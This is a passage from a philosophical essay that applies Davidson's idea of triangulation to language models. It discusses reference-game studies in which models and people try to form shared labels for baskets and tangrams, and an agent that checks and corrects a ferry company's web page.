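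A blind woman who is told that a banana is yellow can still hold and smell the same banana as the friend who tells her, so she is missing only one property of a thing they share. Davidson says in *Turing's Test* that the blind can perceive the same things as the sighted. Even colour affects her in other ways, since a black car left in the sun gets hotter to the touch than a white one. A text-only model can't perceive the banana, the friend or the sun, just as she can't see colour. Izzy, who grew up in a chamber with only a screen, would be a closer match for the model, but he is imaginary. So the studies show how much words can add for someone who already shares a world with her informants, but not what words could do alone.

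### Baskets and tangrams

Suppose Ann sends a photograph of the boat to a model that also takes images. The boat caused the photograph, and the photograph affects both Ann and the model, so the model has its own response to it and can tell her that the hull looks more orange than red. We can ask whether they are talking about the boat or the photograph, as we could with the people who watched the flood on television. The model's history is also closer to what Davidson wanted. It learned to use "dog" partly from pictures of dogs, whereas the computer with a camera had only a rule its engineer wrote.

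Reference games test whether such a model also responds properly to its partner's responses. One player, the director, describes pictures of objects that have no ordinary names, and the other, the matcher, has to find them. They then repeat the game with the same objects, and human partners usually settle on a short label for each. One pair called a basket the "scary rodent", which would mean nothing to anyone else. Psychologists call this agreement a conceptual pact. In Davidson's terms, a passing theory that worked once has become the prior theory for the next round.

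In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had 89 pairs match 12 baskets over four rounds by typing to each other. The AI player was OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 32 | About 80% | Up 4 points |
| AI | AI | 18 | About 92% | Down 5 points |
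| AI | Human | 17 | About 85% | Down 15 points |
| Human | AI | 22 | Lowest of the four | No clear change |

Human pairs also used fewer words with each round. Pairs of models started with about three times as many words and did not use fewer over time. AI matchers often repeated a whole description back, where a person would type "got it". AI directors sometimes added new details to a description that had already worked, or began describing the baskets in the wrong order. Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no ability to build common ground.

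Other experiments suggest that conclusion is too strong. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people and GPT-5 played with tangrams, abstract figures made from simple shapes. Pairs of models improved until they were almost always right, and did better than pairs of people. But mixed pairs did poorly, even when the model had instructions to write more like a human.

In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), including authors from both earlier studies, tried to explain why those studies disagreed. They ran 40 sessions in which two copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 matched baskets over five rounds. In half of the sessions the instructions were to be informative but concise, and in the other half the director was told to shorten its descriptions over the rounds. GPT-5.5 used about 710 words a round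 with the first instructions. With the second, it used 76 per cent fewer, settled on labels such as "tall cylinder", and was still 97.5 per cent accurate in the last round. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so being told to shorten descriptions may not explain the whole difference.

Accuracy was high under both sets of instructions, even for GPT-5.2, which had got steadily worse in the first basket study. One likely reason is that the models could now see the pictures from earlier rounds. Before, they had only the words from those rounds, so they could no longer see which basket a phrase had picked out, whereas a person would remember it. This supports Davidson's view that a speaker needs a history with things as well as with words.

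The researchers treat shorter descriptions as evidence of common ground, because people who trust a shared label stop explaining it. But people also shorten their messages to save effort typing, and a model has less reason to do that. Davidson never required brevity, only that each partner could interpret the other, so the better evidence against models is how badly they did with human partners. The June paper also describes a study in which people adopted GPT-4.1's expressions more often than it adopted theirs, and it often failed to change its assumptions after a correction.

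Success between two copies of one model is also weak evidence of triangulation. Two copies that see a basket in the same way will tend to agree on a description, even a wrong one, so neither gives the other much of a second viewpoint. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), 45 pairs of AI agents succeeded at a tangram task without forming conceptual pacts, and the similarities in their descriptions were not specific to their partners. When Zeng's group paired GPT-5.2 with models from Google and Anthropic, no pair was more than 63 per cent accurate in the last round, though the group ran each pairing at most twice.

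Models may be able to get better at forming conventions. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that they improved after further training on examples from human conversations, even in a reference game not used in training.

### An agent that can go and look

An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act and receive the results. Suppose Ann asks one to correct a sailing time on a ferry company's website. It changes the page, loads it, finds an error and fixes it. Ann says the page still shows the old time. The agent loads the page again, finds the new time, and suggests that her browser has saved an old copy. She clears the saved copy and sees the new time.

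All three sides of the triangle are present here. Ann and the agent both respond to the page and to what the other says about it. Each can also be wrong about the page and find out by checking it. The text-only model had to rely on Ann to point out its mistake about the boat, but the agent found its first error before she had seen the page.

Quandt, in *AI in society*, uses triangulation as a model for teams of people and machines. He thinks machines can fit the model more or less well, and Davidson also thought thoughtfulness was best treated as a matter of degree, as in a growing child. Quandt's example near the bottom of the scale is a robot vacuum cleaner that reports "dirt" but can't tell soil from crumbs or fur, so it lacks the concept of dirt. The agent is much further up, since it can tell a wrong time on the page from an old copy of the page. But Quandt also thinks that acting together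 requires shared intentions, and a successful repair doesn't show that the agent had any.

An agent can also have some of the history that Davidson required. Developers often train agents by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success, so the results of past actions have shaped how they deal with files and programs. Most agents have had far less contact with boats and bananas. If Ann and her agent disagree about whether the ferry has docked, the agent can check the company's website, but then it relies on whoever updates the site. If the harbour has a camera on the pier, the agent can look at the ferry, and Ann can walk down and check.
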